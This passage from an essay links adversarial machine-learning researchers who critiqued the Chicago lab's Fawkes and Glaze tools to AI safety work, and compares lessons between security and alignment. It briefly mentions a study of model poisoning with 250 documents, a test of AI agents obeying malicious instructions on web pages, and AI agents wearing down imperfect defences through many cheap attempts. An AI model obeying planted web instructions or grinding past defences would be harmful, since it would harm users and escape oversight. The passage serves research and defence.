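Some of the clearest personal links to AI safety are through critics of the Chicago tools. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the main critiques of Fawkes and Glaze as well as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and moved from Google to Anthropic in 2025. Javier Rando, another co-author of the Glaze critique, worked with Anthropic on the study of 250 poisoned documents. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, who co-wrote both critiques, had earlier worked with Eykholt and colleagues on fooling detectors.

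Ivan Evtimov later joined Meta and co-wrote a 2025 test of whether AI agents obey malicious instructions on web pages. Other former students, such as Yulong Cao, stayed closer to their original subjects. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* while at Google, later co-founded Anthropic.

### What each field could borrow

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) recommends several habits from computer security, including overlapping defences and a shared database of known attacks. Evtimov and colleagues add the "work factor" principle, which dates from 1975. It holds that an imperfect defence can be useful if it makes an attack take more effort than it is worth. This works well against human criminals, who have limited time. It may work less well against an AI agent that can make thousands of attempts with little effort, so alignment researchers would have to measure again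 how much effort an attack takes.

Security researchers could pay more attention to accidental failures. In a commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, most failures came from natural changes that the developers couldn't have predicted. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that stop signs also appear on shirts, open gates and the sides of buses. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) extends this concern to agents that operate computers and can do damage without malicious input.

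The Chicago lab encountered a small version of the scoring problem when WebGlaze's CLIP check passed some weakly protected pictures. Alignment researchers have studied this kind of failure for years, and their methods could help the lab test its next automatic measure before artists rely on it.
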